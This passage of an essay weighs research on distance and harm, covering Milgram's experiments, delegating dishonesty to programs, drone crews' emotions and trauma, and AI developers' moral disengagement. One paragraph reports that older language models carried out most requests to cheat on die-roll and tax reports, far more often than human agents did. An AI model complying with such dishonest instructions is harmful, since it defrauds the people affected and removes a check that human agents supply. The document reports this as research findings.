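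Milgram's results left open whether volunteers held back because they could see the victim or because he could see them. *Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries* (Molho, Soraperra and colleagues, 2025) reports that people acted more generously when they received information about how their choices would affect others than when they could avoid it, while being watched by strangers had a negligible effect. Being watched by a stranger differs from being watched by the victim, but the finding suggests that knowing the consequences matters more than having an audience. Part of what looks like an effect of sight may therefore be an effect of information, which a developer could get from an incident report without meeting anyone.

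### One victim or sixteen

An AI product often affects a great many people, most of them slightly. *Generous with individuals and selfish to the masses* (Alós-Ferrer, García-Segarra and Ritschel, 2022) reports a financial version of this, an experiment with 640 students called the Big Robber game. Half the students were "robbers", who could each anonymously take half, a third, a tenth or none of the earnings of 16 others. Taking half yielded about 100 euros, or roughly 6 euros per victim.

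More than half of the robbers took the maximum, over 80 per cent took at least a third, and almost nobody declined to rob. Yet the same students behaved generously in games with one other person. When they had 10 euros to divide, for example, they typically gave some away, even though the recipient could not punish them for keeping it all.

Arithmetic of Compassion's *Harming Many People is Easier than Harming One* connects this with compassion fade, the finding that people are more willing to help one individual than many. A simpler explanation is that the robbers had about ten times as much to gain as in the game with 10 euros. The experiment changed the number of victims and the possible gain at the same time.

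*Selfish to the Masses* explains this by the size of the gain and how unequal the result looks. If one person keeps all 10 units and the other gets nothing, their shares differ by 100 percentage points. If everyone starts with 10 units and a robber takes half from each of 16 people, the robber ends up with 90 of the 170 units (53 per cent) and each victim with 5 (3 per cent), a difference of 50 points. Someone who dislikes inequality would therefore mind the robbery less, even though the robber gains 80 units. To find out whether the number of victims matters in itself, an experimenter would have to offer the same 100 euros at the expense of one person.

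A software company can similarly make a large profit from a small harm to each of many customers. But the robbers knew exactly what each victim would lose, so even if they cared too little about the loss, they didn't underestimate it.

### Letting someone else do it

In another of Milgram's versions, the volunteer only read out the memory test while a second man, also working for Milgram, operated the switches. Thirty-seven of 40 volunteers stayed to the end, compared with 26 of 40 when volunteers operated the switches themselves. The victim was no further away, but the volunteer no longer delivered the shock.

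Machines make this kind of delegation much more common. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had Americans report ten die rolls for one cent per point, so reporting a 6 always paid the most. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a simple program to do it. In the first study, with 597 people, everyone in the delegation groups had to use the program. In the second, with 801 people, they could choose whether to use it, and about half did. The results were almost the same in both studies.

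| How participants reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | about 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of examples to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The proposed reason is that people dislike seeing themselves as cheats. Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows 1, report 6" can't avoid noticing that it is a lie. Turning a dial towards profit produces the same lie without the person having to spell it out. Köbis and colleagues predicted the low honesty with the dial and the training examples, but not the fall from 95 to 75 per cent among people who wrote explicit rules.

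Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person who set it at random would look honest about 14 per cent of the time, which is nearly the observed rate. The low figure therefore doesn't prove that 85 per cent of people wanted to cheat, although the drop in honesty also appeared when the researchers analysed the size of the reported rolls. The stakes were at most 60 cents, and only the researchers lost anything.

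A further experiment suggests that delegating to a machine isn't in itself the problem. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that they asked for more from a machine than from a person. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* also reports a tax version, in which people had to declare money they had earned. They intended machines to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and humans 85.0 per cent, a small but real difference. Experiments on delegation between people point the same way. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, for example, found that people who had to choose someone to share money on their behalf tended to pick whoever would give the least.

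The larger difference was in how often agents followed the instructions. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. Language models, all of them now old, carried out about 60 per cent in the tax task and 95 per cent in the die task. Delegating to a person adds a check because that person might object, and this check was much weaker with these models.

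Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people behaved better when they delegated in a game where participants must together contribute enough to avert a shared loss. A selfish program in that game can cost its own user money, whereas someone who cheats in the die task loses nothing.

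### Developers and coding agents

The die-roll results may not extend to developers who hand coding to AI agents. The participants were a cross-section of the American public, and they worked alone on a task that took minutes. Developers have colleagues, code reviews and a reputation, and a coding agent usually leaves a record of what it did.

However, parts of the experiment imitate a developer's work quite closely. Choosing training examples and setting a goal are two of the main ways to shape an AI system. The researchers showed participants only part of each set of examples, because programmers rarely inspect a whole dataset. Coding agents take instructions in ordinary language, but a developer who tells one to "make the tests pass" or "increase sign-ups" names a target and leaves the method open. That is more like setting the dial than like asking for cheating in ordinary language, as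 a quarter of people did. The result is most likely to carry over where developers give agents goals and don't look closely at how the agents reach them.

Even then, it would explain only part of what could go wrong. The participants could see each roll and knew what an honest report would be. A developer who accepts a thousand lines of code without reading them may not know that they contain anything harmful, and then she has no guilt to avoid.

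### When harm creates distance

Harm to a person can also lead others to distance themselves from that person. *Social Distancing From Innocent Victims by Spatial Distality* (Dawtry, Callan and colleagues, 2026) reports 12 studies of how people respond to innocent victims. In the first, 101 British participants read several stories. In one, a drunk driver hits Frankie at a crossing, and the police either catch the driver or never find him. Participants then dragged the word "You" to one of seven positions on a screen, closer to Frankie's name if they thought they shared Frankie's values and further away if not. On average, they placed themselves about half a position further away when the victim had suffered an injustice.

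In a larger study, 900 people answered questions about the personality of Jamie, who has a savings account. They distanced themselves more from Jamie when hackers had permanently stolen the savings than when the bank had recovered the money (d = 0.36). But they distanced themselves much more from a Jamie who got the money back than from one who was never robbed (d = 1.16), so most of the distancing didn't depend on the injustice going uncorrected.

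The explanation comes from just-world theory, which holds that people need to believe everyone gets what they deserve. An innocent victim who resembles you threatens this belief, and deciding that you have little in common reduces the threat. Blame doesn't seem to explain the distancing, since a separate group rated victims of injustice as no more to blame. That group did rate them as slightly less good people, but neither rating accounted for the distancing. Dawtry and colleagues also found the reverse effect, in which people thought the same misfortune more unjust when it happened to someone placed close to them on the screen.

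These studies measured distance by asking people how similar they were to someone in a story, and the participants had not caused the harm. A developer who has caused harm may have a stronger motive to distance herself from the victim, though the studies didn't test that. An engineer on Draft One who learns that it has turned a man's "yeah" into a confession might come to think of him as quite unlike her. An interviewer who met her afterwards could easily conclude that feeling remote from suspects had led to the harm, even though the feeling came later. Milgram's and Rutchick's experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decided how far away the victim was.

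### Metres, sight or acting oneself

Physical distance has the weakest support of the three. Students in Rutchick's study killed about as readily from across a continent as from nearby, which fits Nagel and Waldmann's results on obligation. The difference was not statistically significant, which doesn't rule out a small effect, but there is little reason to think moving an engineer from San Francisco to Denver would make her more careful about arrests in Colorado.

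People are probably somewhat readier to harm someone they cannot see. The blur-filter research provides the clearest evidence because it changed only visibility, although it concerns selfishness rather than injury. Milgram's figures suggest a larger effect, but they also include the effects of everything else that changed when the victim came into the room.

The sense of acting oneself has the most support, because the largest differences appeared when someone else threw the switch or a program worked out how to cheat. This sense is most closely related to causal distance, which is large in AI development. A researcher who chooses a training objective for a general model never writes the false sentence in a police report, and neither does the Axon engineer who connects the model to a camera.

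But the volunteers in Milgram's experiment could read the voltage on the switches, the robbers knew how much they were taking, and the people who turned the dial could see what the die had shown. If developers resemble them, they may recognise a harm and estimate its risk accurately, yet still go ahead because it doesn't feel like their own doing.

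## What does research on drone crews show about harm at a distance?

Armed drone crews kill real people from thousands of miles away, which no laboratory experiment can imitate. A US Air Force crew usually works from a base in the United States. The pilot, an officer, flies the aircraft and releases the weapon. The sensor operator, who is enlisted, keeps the camera on the target and may guide the weapon with a laser. Both watch the strike on large screens and often keep watching afterwards. Some have seen survivors pick up recognisable body parts and prepare them for burial.

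### The video-game prediction

Many critics expected drone crews to kill as if playing a video game. Philip Alston, then the United Nations' special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, warned in 2010 of a "'Playstation' mentality to killing", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US defends unmanned drone attacks after harsh UN report*. The idea predates armed drones. Cummings (2006) recounts in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that the military writer Dave Grossman used the phrase "Nintendo warfare" in 1995. Grossman argued that soldiers become less resistant to killing as their distance from the enemy grows, and that looking through a screen or thermal sight also creates emotional distance.

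Joseph Campo was an Air Force lieutenant colonel who had flown both fighter jets and drones. His *Distance in War* (2015) quotes two bolder claims about how drone operators experience killing, which he thought were mostly guesswork. Lambèr Royakkers and Rinie van Est claimed that operators aim at blips on a screen, "not fully consciously aware that these blips are human beings". Laurie Calhoun wrote that, for the person doing it, killing by drone is no different from playing a video game.

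The prediction is that crews don't grasp that the people on the screen are real, feel little after killing them, and kill too readily as a result. Nearly all the research is about what crews feel.

### What 111 crew members told Campo

Campo interviewed 111 pilots and sensor operators from 13 squadrons, all of whom had killed someone remotely. Eighty-two (74 per cent) reported a significant emotional response to their first kill. Positive emotions such as pride and excitement were more common (57 per cent) than negative ones such as sadness, anger and shock (32 per cent), and 17 people had both. Those 17 were typically glad to have protected friendly troops and troubled at having taken a life. All but three interviewees remembered physical signs of nerves before their first strike, such as shaking hands or a racing heart.

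For most people the negative emotions passed quickly. Ten of the 111 said theirs had lasted more than 48 hours. Seven said the reaction had disrupted their work or private life, and seven said they still hadn't got over it.

Every interviewee rejected the comparison with video games. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Campo asked them how they knew that the video in their cockpit was not a video game, and few people would tell a senior officer that they didn't know. The reports of shaking hands are better evidence, although they also rely on memory.

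Campo's results make it hard to argue that crews feel nothing or don't know that they are killing people. Distance may still weaken their reactions, as Campo acknowledges. Two-thirds of his interviewees reported no negative emotion after their first kill, which is consistent with that possibility, but he didn't compare them with soldiers who had killed at close range.

The sample has gaps too. The interviewees were volunteers, though Campo says squadrons mostly sent whoever could spare an hour. He did not interview people who had left flying duties because of psychological trauma. An Air Force psychologist told him there had been fewer than ten such cases in four years in Air Combat Command, the part of the Air Force most of his interviewees belonged to.

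### Sharper pictures and longer watching

Some of Campo's interviewees had carried out strikes using a new high-definition camera, and none of them thought it had changed their response. One said, "The gore was more in HD, but it didn't bother me". If seeing a victim makes harm harder to commit or to bear, a clearer picture should have made their reactions stronger.

This is weak evidence against an effect of sight. Campo relied on people's own impressions of what had influenced them, and for security reasons he did not publish how many had used the new camera. The new camera only improved a picture that was already clear, and nobody in the study had killed without seeing the target.

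Following a target for a long time did not seem to matter either. Some crews had tracked a person for more than a day before the strike, yet all of Campo's interviewees denied having formed a personal connection with a target. Tanner Yackley, a former sensor operator, remembers his work differently. In the Special Operations Association of America's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*, he describes watching a man play with his children, hug his wife and feed his goats, then walk to another compound and build a bomb. He thinks people are not built for such work. Yackley was speaking more than ten years after he left, whereas Campo's interviewees were still flying, and it may be harder to admit to a bond with a target while still carrying out strikes.

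### Strikes that endangered the wrong people

Campo found much larger differences when he compared first strikes with strikes in which something had gone wrong or friendly troops were in danger.

| Type of strike | Any emotional response | Negative emotions | Negative emotions relative to a first strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| First strike without any of the events below | 71.6% | 27.9% | 1 |
| Friendly troops in danger | 89.5% | 52.6% | 1.9 times |
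| Actual or near collateral damage | 77.8% | 66.7% | 2.4 times |
| Actual or near unintended casualties | 81.8% | 72.7% | 2.6 times |

Campo writes that negative emotions were 4.1 times more likely after actual or near collateral damage than after a first strike, and 7.2 times more likely after actual or near unintended casualties. These figures are odds ratios, which exaggerate the difference when an outcome is common. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The chance of a negative reaction was 72.7% for unintended casualties and 27.9% for a first strike, so the odds were about 2.7 and 0.39. The ratio of those odds is roughly 7, but the reaction was only 2.6 times as common. For collateral damage, the published percentages give an odds ratio of about 5, so the 4.1 figure may rest on a slightly different baseline.

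The groups were also small. Campo withheld the number of strikes of each type, but his percentages would fit as few as 9 strikes with collateral damage and 11 with unintended casualties. The differences in negative emotions were still statistically significant, but memory may have inflated them, since crew members are more likely to forget a near miss that didn't affect them.

Even so, the pattern makes sense. Crew members were upset by harm they had nearly caused, and one was close to tears "when it hit me what we almost did". They would have had no reason to react this way if they had seen the figures on the screen as mere blips.

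Crews were most likely to have an emotional response of any kind when friendly troops were in danger. They had usually never met these soldiers, but they spoke by radio to a controller on the ground with them, who asked for help and sometimes reported back. One man felt like a complete failure after some of the enemy escaped, until the controller phoned to say that the weapon had helped the controller's unit break away. The technology also connected crews with the people in the target area, but much less fully, and nobody on the radio spoke for them.

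### Surveys of trauma symptoms

*An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) reports on an anonymous online survey of 1,084 Air Force drone operators. Forty-seven of them, or 4.3 per cent, reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which a person relives a traumatic event, avoids reminders of it and stays constantly on edge. Most estimates of PTSD among troops returning from deployment are between 10 and 18 per cent, though some are as low as 4 per cent.

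The survey didn't record which events had caused anyone's symptoms, and they did not necessarily come from killing. Operators with more than two years in the job were 2.6 times as likely to meet the criteria as newer ones, and those who worked more than 50 hours a week were 2.4 times as likely as those who worked less. When the analysis included all the other personal and work factors, these ratios fell to about 1.8 and 1.7 and were no longer clearly different from 1. Longer hours mean more exposure to violence on screen, but also less sleep. About two-thirds of the operators changed shifts every one to three months, and trouble sleeping was the most common complaint among those who did not meet the criteria. A quarter of the operators had also been deployed to combat before joining drone units.

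In *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder*, Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues (2014) report that drone operators named too few staff, extra administrative work, rotating shifts and long hours as their main sources of stress. A 2010 survey found that 5 per cent of drone operators were at high risk of PTSD, compared with 2 per cent of airmen at the same bases who had no part in combat. That difference may be due to remote combat or to the shifts.

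*Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019) reports on a later survey of 715 drone personnel who had witnessed at least one traumatic event in real time. Of these, 6.15 per cent met the PTSD symptom criteria. The later survey left out people without such exposure and used a newer checklist, so the increase from 4.3 per cent doesn't show that crews' health had worsened. Long hours again predicted symptoms, as did the number of times someone had seen enemy forces kill bystanders or had felt partly responsible for bystanders' injuries or deaths.

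Witnessing harm seems to distress crews even when they did not cause it, as with killings by enemy forces. Yackley, too, says that what people on the ground did to one another stayed with him most. The link between responsibility and symptoms is harder to interpret because the newer PTSD checklist asks about self-blame, so a person who blames himself for a death will tend to score higher on both.

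### Who stays silent

Only 49 per cent of the operators invited to the 2014 survey took part. If none of the others had symptoms, the true rate would be about 2.1 per cent. If the others were twice as likely to have symptoms as those who answered, it would be about 6.5 per cent. Chappelle and colleagues could not tell which figure was closer, because people in distress may be especially keen to answer such a survey or to avoid it.

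Survey respondents may also understate their symptoms. Fewer than 1 per cent of drone operators had a PTSD diagnosis in their medical records, compared with 4.3 per cent who reported the symptoms anonymously. Part of the gap exists because reporting symptoms on a questionnaire is not the same as being diagnosed. But aircrew also have a strong reason to avoid doctors, because a mental-health diagnosis can ground them for months. Yackley says he lost his flying status because he took a common type of antidepressant.

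### Comparisons with pilots in the air

Pilots of crewed aircraft are a useful comparison because they have the same incentive to hide their symptoms. *Pilots Show Similar Mental Health Outcomes* (Psychiatric News, 2013) describes Jean Otto and Bryant Webber's analysis of the records of 709 drone pilots and 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft who served between 2003 and 2011. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Otto and Webber found no significant difference in diagnoses of PTSD, depression or anxiety.

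Air Force records up to June 2019 cover many more people and show a slightly different pattern. Drone pilots received diagnoses of mental-health or behavioural problems at 0.44 times the rate of Air Force members in other jobs, after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and deployments. For pilots of crewed aircraft who had been deployed, the figure was 0.31, so the drone pilots' rate was about 40 per cent higher than theirs. Some of this difference may arise because the analysis counted anyone who had ever been a drone pilot as one throughout, even if their problem began while they were in a fighter squadron.

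Drone crew members other than pilots, including sensor operators, had about the same overall rate of mental health diagnoses as the rest of the Air Force, but a 32 per cent higher rate of PTSD. Sensor operators watch the same strikes as pilots but don't go through the same selection, and it is hard to say whether pilots are healthier, more guarded or both.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of distance, because pilots aren't randomly assigned to drones or jets and the two jobs differ in several ways. A jet pilot can be shot down, and that danger is a cause of PTSD. A drone pilot is physically safe but works rotating shifts and goes home to a family after a strike. If safety lowers the rate of illness and close-up views of death raise it, the two effects could cancel out, leaving both groups with similar rates.

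Drone operators and pilots of crewed aircraft may not differ much in what they see. Mary Cummings, a former F-18 fighter pilot, told LiveScience that she had seen everything "through cameras and TV screens", just as drone operators do. In her view, being 5,000 miles away is not hugely different from being five miles up. If both groups kill by way of a screen, comparing them can't show how the screen affects them.

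### Moral injury

PTSD is an awkward measure for people who are in no danger themselves, so researchers have turned to moral injury, the lasting distress that comes from doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something one believes is wrong. Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues presented the newest Air Force data in August 2026, in *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel*. They surveyed about 370 drone personnel on how often they had experienced 16 types of combat event on screen, how well their colleagues and leaders supported them, and whether they had signs of moral injury.

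Moral injury was about twice as strongly related to events on screen as to support. It was most strongly related to events that involved noncombatants or made people feel responsible. Good leaders seemed to help mainly with feelings of betrayal, which are one part of moral injury.

This agrees with Campo's interviews and the 2019 survey, but some of the agreement may come from overlapping questions. The moral injury scale includes questions about whether people have witnessed or done things they consider wrong. Someone who has watched a child die in a strike will therefore report it both as a combat event and as a sign of moral injury, even if she has recovered well. Colon Rivera and colleagues also suspect that people who experienced the worst events are more likely to leave, in which case surveying those who remain would understate the damage.

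The US defence act for fiscal year 2026 may lead to better data. It requires the Secretary of Defense to study PTSD, moral injury, depression and burnout among drone crews and the intelligence staff who support them.

### What carries over to AI developers

Drone crews are physically and usually socially distant from the people they kill, but little time and few steps separate their actions from the deaths. A missile lands soon after release, and the crew watches it hit a particular person. Most AI developers are in the opposite position. Their users may live in the same city, but months and several organisations separate a design decision from its effects.

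Being thousands of miles away did not stop drone crews from understanding what they had done or, in most cases, from reacting to it. This is further reason to doubt that an engineer in San Francisco would care more about arrests in Colorado if she moved to Denver. But we can learn little from crews about what happens when someone never sees the affected person and can't connect her own work with the outcome.

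To be in a sensor operator's position, an engineer on Draft One would have to watch an arrest live, see the program turn a man's "yeah" into a confession, and then follow him to his cell. Normally she sees none of this, nor does she see the near misses, which upset Campo's interviewees a great deal. Draft One keeps no first drafts, so Axon's engineers are unlikely to hear of a false confession that an officer caught in time.

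The finding about friendly troops may carry over better to developers, because it depends on whom people hear from. If developers respond as drone crews did, Axon's weekly meetings with the Fort Collins police would make its staff feel strongly about officers' problems, but would do much less to make them feel strongly about the problems of the people officers arrest.

Some AI workers do resemble drone crews. Red-teamers, who test systems by provoking harmful behaviour, may spend hours looking at disturbing output. This could distress them too, although the victims in a red-teaming exercise are usually imaginary.

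### Weapon designers and moral buffers

Most AI developers are more like the engineers who design weapons and their control screens than like drone crews. These engineers also work long before any harm occurs and leave the use of their products to others. An important difference is that weapons are meant to hurt people, so a missile designer already knows her product could kill someone. The developer of a report-writing tool has to think of a possible harm before she can estimate how likely it is.

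Cummings argues that designers can create a "moral buffer", psychological distance that lets users separate themselves from the consequences of their actions. This buffer can help people avoid blaming themselves, though it is distinct from moral disengagement. It works partly by making the victim seem remote and partly by making the computer seem responsible.

One of her examples is a program for planning missile strikes whose help function appeared as a cheerful cartoon dog. She thinks such a friendly image could make it easier to plan someone's death without dwelling on it. Another example is APACHE, a system hospitals use to judge when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant it only to advise doctors, but a doctor could come to feel that the computer had decided to end life support.

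Draft One could act as a buffer in the same way. An officer who signs a false statement can tell himself that the software wrote it. The absurd passages that Fort Collins switched off worked against this by making it harder to sign a report without reading it. Cummings describes some evidence that accountability helps, from a flight simulation in which people who had to justify their performance made fewer mistakes caused by trusting the automation too much.

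The concept is plausible, but Cummings argues for it without testing it. She relies heavily on Milgram's experiments and on Grossman's account of distance and killing, and she does not measure how drone crews or missile planners respond to different screens. Campo's interviews count against a strong version of her view, because the drone's controls did not shield crews from all emotion, but the interviews do not rule out a weaker buffer.

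Cummings also gives no evidence that designers themselves feel remote from the victims. Her argument is about how an interface affects its user. Whoever chose the cartoon dog may have given no thought to the people under the missiles, or may simply have copied the office software of the time.

### Distress is not accuracy

All the crew studies measured emotions, symptoms or a sense of responsibility. None tested how accurately crews estimate the chance of civilian deaths before a strike. The distress the studies measured came after the harm, whereas a developer has to judge a risk in advance.

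One of Cummings's examples does concern a mistaken judgement of risk. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone aboard. They believed the aircraft was descending towards them, but it was climbing. Their display did not show how fast its altitude was changing, so they had to work this out from successive readings during combat. They overestimated the danger to their ship because the display lacked this figure, not because they felt remote from the passengers. The designers who left it out may have cared a great deal about passengers and still not foreseen how sailors would read the screen under pressure.

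Campo's interviews are the closest thing to a test of how drone crews judge risk. Twenty-two people described an occasion when they had orders to strike but something about the target or its surroundings felt wrong. Each delayed, asked questions and argued for a different course of action, and each believed that this had probably prevented unintended deaths. These accounts are hard to reconcile with the idea that distance makes people kill without thinking. But assessing whether crews judge such risks well would also require information about strikes they delayed without good reason, and strikes in which nothing felt wrong and civilians died.

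## How do AI developers explain their responsibility for people they never meet?

A developer can estimate a harm correctly and still help to cause it if the harm doesn't feel like her fault. The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people avoid feeling at fault. In his theory, people normally keep to their moral standards because they expect to feel guilt or shame if they break them. But they can switch off this restraint for a particular act and keep their standards for everything else. Distance from deployment may make this easier.

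### Eight ways to avoid self-blame

*Machiavellian Ways to Academic Cheating* groups Bandura's eight mechanisms by what a person reinterprets: the act itself (three mechanisms), their own part in it (two), its consequences (one) or the victim (two). The examples below are invented and concern a report-writing tool like Draft One.

| Mechanism | What a developer might think | Should distance strengthen it? |
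|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | "Every hour we save goes into protecting the public." | Probably not |
| Euphemistic labelling | "That's a transcription artefact, not a false confession." | Probably not |
| Advantageous comparison | "A tired officer makes worse mistakes." | Probably not |
| Displacement of responsibility | "The police department decides how to use it." | Yes |
| Diffusion of responsibility | "Hundreds of us worked on this." | Yes |
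| Ignoring or distorting consequences | "Nobody has complained, so it must be fine." | Yes |
| Dehumanisation | The suspect is only "Speaker 2" in a transcript. | Yes |
| Blaming the victim | "He should have answered more clearly." | Probably not |

A long causal chain gives developers more people with whom they can share responsibility, or to whom they can shift all of it. People can ignore consequences more easily when they don't see the effects or know the victims, according to *Moral Disengagement, Dark Triad and Face Mask Wearing during the COVID-19 Pandemic*. Social distance could also make it easier for developers to forget that the person in the transcript has a mind. The other four mechanisms of moral disengagement work equally well when the victim is close.

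In the standard case of displaced responsibility, someone blames an authority who gave the order, as Milgram's volunteers could blame the experimenter. A developer in a supply chain more often points to a customer who will make a decision later. That can be a better defence, because the customer has a choice, but it can be a worse one if the customer knows less about the product than the developer does.

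Only one of the eight mechanisms of moral disengagement, ignoring or distorting consequences, necessarily lowers a person's estimate of harm. A developer who thinks "hundreds of us worked on this" may still know how many false confessions to expect from the system. So even if distance makes developers disengage, they may not underestimate the risk.

### Experiments on dehumanisation

Some evidence for displaced responsibility comes from experiments on delegation. Milgram's volunteers were more willing to continue giving shocks when another man operated the switches, and people cheated more when they could turn a dial towards profit and have a program make the false claims. The most useful experiments on dehumanisation separate harming people for gain from harming them as punishment.

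*Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* (Rai, Valdesolo and Graham, 2017) defines dehumanisation as failing to recognise that someone has a mind, with plans, pains and feelings such as love or anger. In one of its five online experiments, 363 Americans imagined that they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb. Some imagined doing it for $2 million, and others to punish him for recruiting poor young women into prostitution. The stranger was described either as John, a 29-year-old with brown hair who was ambitious and imaginative but high-strung and insecure, or only as "a man". Participants rated their willingness to break his thumb from 1 to 7.

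| Reason for breaking the thumb | John | "A man" |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 3.90 | 4.64 |
| Punishment | 4.13 | 4.04 |

People were more willing to hurt the anonymous man for money (d of about 0.33), but anonymity made no clear difference when the motive was punishment. This contrast between the two motives is uncertain, because chance would produce a gap this large about 9 per cent of the time even if anonymity mattered equally for both.

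Two of the other experiments support the contrast more firmly. In one, with 101 participants, people who saw less of a mind in Iraqi civilians were more supportive of drone strikes that killed civilians as collateral damage (a correlation of 0.34), but seeing less of a mind in terrorists did not predict support for strikes that killed terrorists. In the other, 352 people read about a stranger, and some imagined pricking his finger with a pin. Those who imagined doing it for $10 then rated him as less human than those who imagined no harm did (3.91 against 4.46 out of 5). Those who imagined doing it as punishment did not see him as less human. Planning to profit at someone's expense can therefore lead people to dehumanise that person, much as Dawtry and colleagues' participants distanced themselves from people who had already suffered.

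Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025), in *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*, dispute the claim about punishment, arguing that seeing people as less than human can make violence against them look necessary and even righteous. Their meta-analysis of 128,022 participants found a correlation of 0.35 between dehumanisation and support for violence, and the link remained after they accounted for dislike. But they studied open denials of humanity, such as placing a group near the four-legged end of a drawing of human evolution, whereas Rai and colleagues asked about mental abilities.

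That dispute matters little for AI developers, who are rarely trying to punish anyone. Any harm their products do is usually a by-product of something profitable or useful. Developers are also unlikely to describe suspects as less evolved. The stranger described only as "a man" is a closer parallel, because an engineer in San Francisco knows about as little about the next person a Colorado officer will stop. That description left out details about the man without insulting him, so the experiment may show an effect of anonymity rather than of denying that he has a mind. Either way, the participants knew exactly what they would be doing to him, whereas developers often don't know what their products will do to people.

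### Questionnaires and conduct

Researchers usually measure moral disengagement by asking people how much they agree with typical excuses. Bandura and three colleagues published the best-known questionnaire in 1996. It has 32 statements, four for each mechanism. Many concern children's behaviour, such as whether a gang member deserves blame for trouble the gang causes. *Moral Disengagement as a Self-Regulatory Cognitive Process of Transgressions* tests Bandura's scale on Chilean adolescents. Shorter versions for adults cover topics such as following a boss's orders.

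People who agree with more of the excuses behave somewhat worse. Gini, Pozzoli and Hymel (2014) combined 27 samples of children and adolescents, with 17,776 participants, and found a correlation of 0.28 between moral disengagement and aggression. Differences in disengagement therefore account for about 8 per cent of the differences in aggression. *The Motivational Underpinnings of Intentions to Use Doping in Sport* lists academic cheating and misconduct at work among the other behaviours that research has linked to moral disengagement.

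These correlations don't show whether the attitude or the behavior came first. A student who has already cheated has a good reason to agree that cheating isn't serious. The questionnaires also measure a general tendency to accept excuses, while the theory is about how someone justifies a particular act to herself. A developer might reject every statement about gangs and bosses and still think that police reports are not her responsibility. The main studies of AI developers use interviews instead, which are closer to particular acts but depend more on the researchers' interpretation.

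### What health-care developers said

*Not in my AI* (Nichol, Halley and colleagues, 2022) draws on hour-long interviews with 40 people who developed predictive software for American health care, recruited between July 2019 and July 2020. Most worked for software companies that specialised in health, and 16 were senior managers. The researchers asked about the benefits, harms and regulation of the developers' products, but not directly about responsibility. They then looked for statements that accepted or deflected responsibility.

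Participants deflected responsibility in eight ways, which only partly match Bandura's. Four play down the risk. Participants said that health data was no more sensitive than financial data, that doctors' gut decisions were scarier than a computer's decisions, that the benefits justified the harms, or that the harms were a problem with some other type of AI. The other four play down the developer's role by pointing to clinicians, users, regulators or the limits of the developer's expertise. One participant compared the software to a cartoon dog that points the way, leaving the clinician to look at the patient and decide.

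Other participants brought up their own responsibility unprompted. One said that whoever tunes a program for approving insurance claims chooses between two kinds of error, paying claims it should reject and rejecting claims it should pay. The participant thought the data scientist had to use her own judgement because the clients don't really understand this choice. The participant would rather see people's claims paid. Another had steered colleagues away from models that predict costs, which can make irrelevant or even slightly harmful predictions.

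In a fuller analysis of the same interviews, 28 people (70 per cent) made at least one morally engaged statement, so at most 12 only deflected. Most of the engaged statements showed only awareness of a moral issue, and fewer recognised a responsibility or an opportunity to act. In Nichol and colleagues' first report, by contrast, almost every statement of awareness also acknowledged developers' responsibility or at least their part in causing harm. Such counts evidently depend a good deal on how researchers define their categories. People may also sound more conscientious than usual when an interviewer from a centre for biomedical ethics asks about harm.

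Nichol and colleagues don't claim that their participants were actually using Bandura's mechanisms, and one of their examples shows why this caution is sensible. One statement they classify as disengagement is that federal law would prevent a certain harm. But the participant who said this had raised and discussed the problem with the company, and accepted the project because the law was in place. If the law was effective, that is roughly what a responsible employee should do. Elsewhere they quote the same participant as an example of moral engagement.

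Of the eight types, the belief that other people's AI causes the harm is the clearest example of a low risk estimate. One participant thought bias might be a problfor medical devices but saw little risk in software that supports clinical decisions. The interviews can't establish whether this was wrong, because that depends on how often the software harmed patients.

### How modules narrow responsibility

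The participants Widder and Nafus interviewed had a wider range of jobs, in eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects. All but one were men. Widder and Nafus trace the participants' sense of responsibility to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts. An engineer who uses a module needs to know what goes in and what comes out, but not how it works inside. This lets many people contribute to one system without understanding all of it, but it also encourages them to treat everything outside their own module, including the people it affects, as somebody else's concern.

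The effect differed along the supply chain. A researcher who had developed a general method for improving machine-learning models was enthusiastic about its endless uses, but couldn't name any dangers beyond those of machine learning in general. Another participant compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment. If a customer turns the pipe into gun barrels, he said, "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun."

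Further down the chain, a technical lead at a company that builds virtual-reality software for defence clients could see how someone might misuse his product. But he was relieved that programme managers dealt with customers, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". The company had created this distance on purpose so that engineers could concentrate on their work.

Widder and Nafus describe developers' ignorance of harm as situational. Their participants could recognise harm once they stepped outside their role as engineers. This suggests that the job defines which harms engineers are supposed to think about, and it counts against the idea that working far from users dulls their general ability to imagine harm.

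Tricia Griffin interviewed more than 40 senior AI developers for a doctoral thesis. In Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, she reports that they compartmentalise but realise that their choices have a moral side. She would leave legal liability with companies and chief executives but expect developers to account for their own decisions. *Excuses, excuses* (2025), which draws on existing studies of developers, likewise finds that they feel responsible for more than their role but have no strong community to examine their choices.

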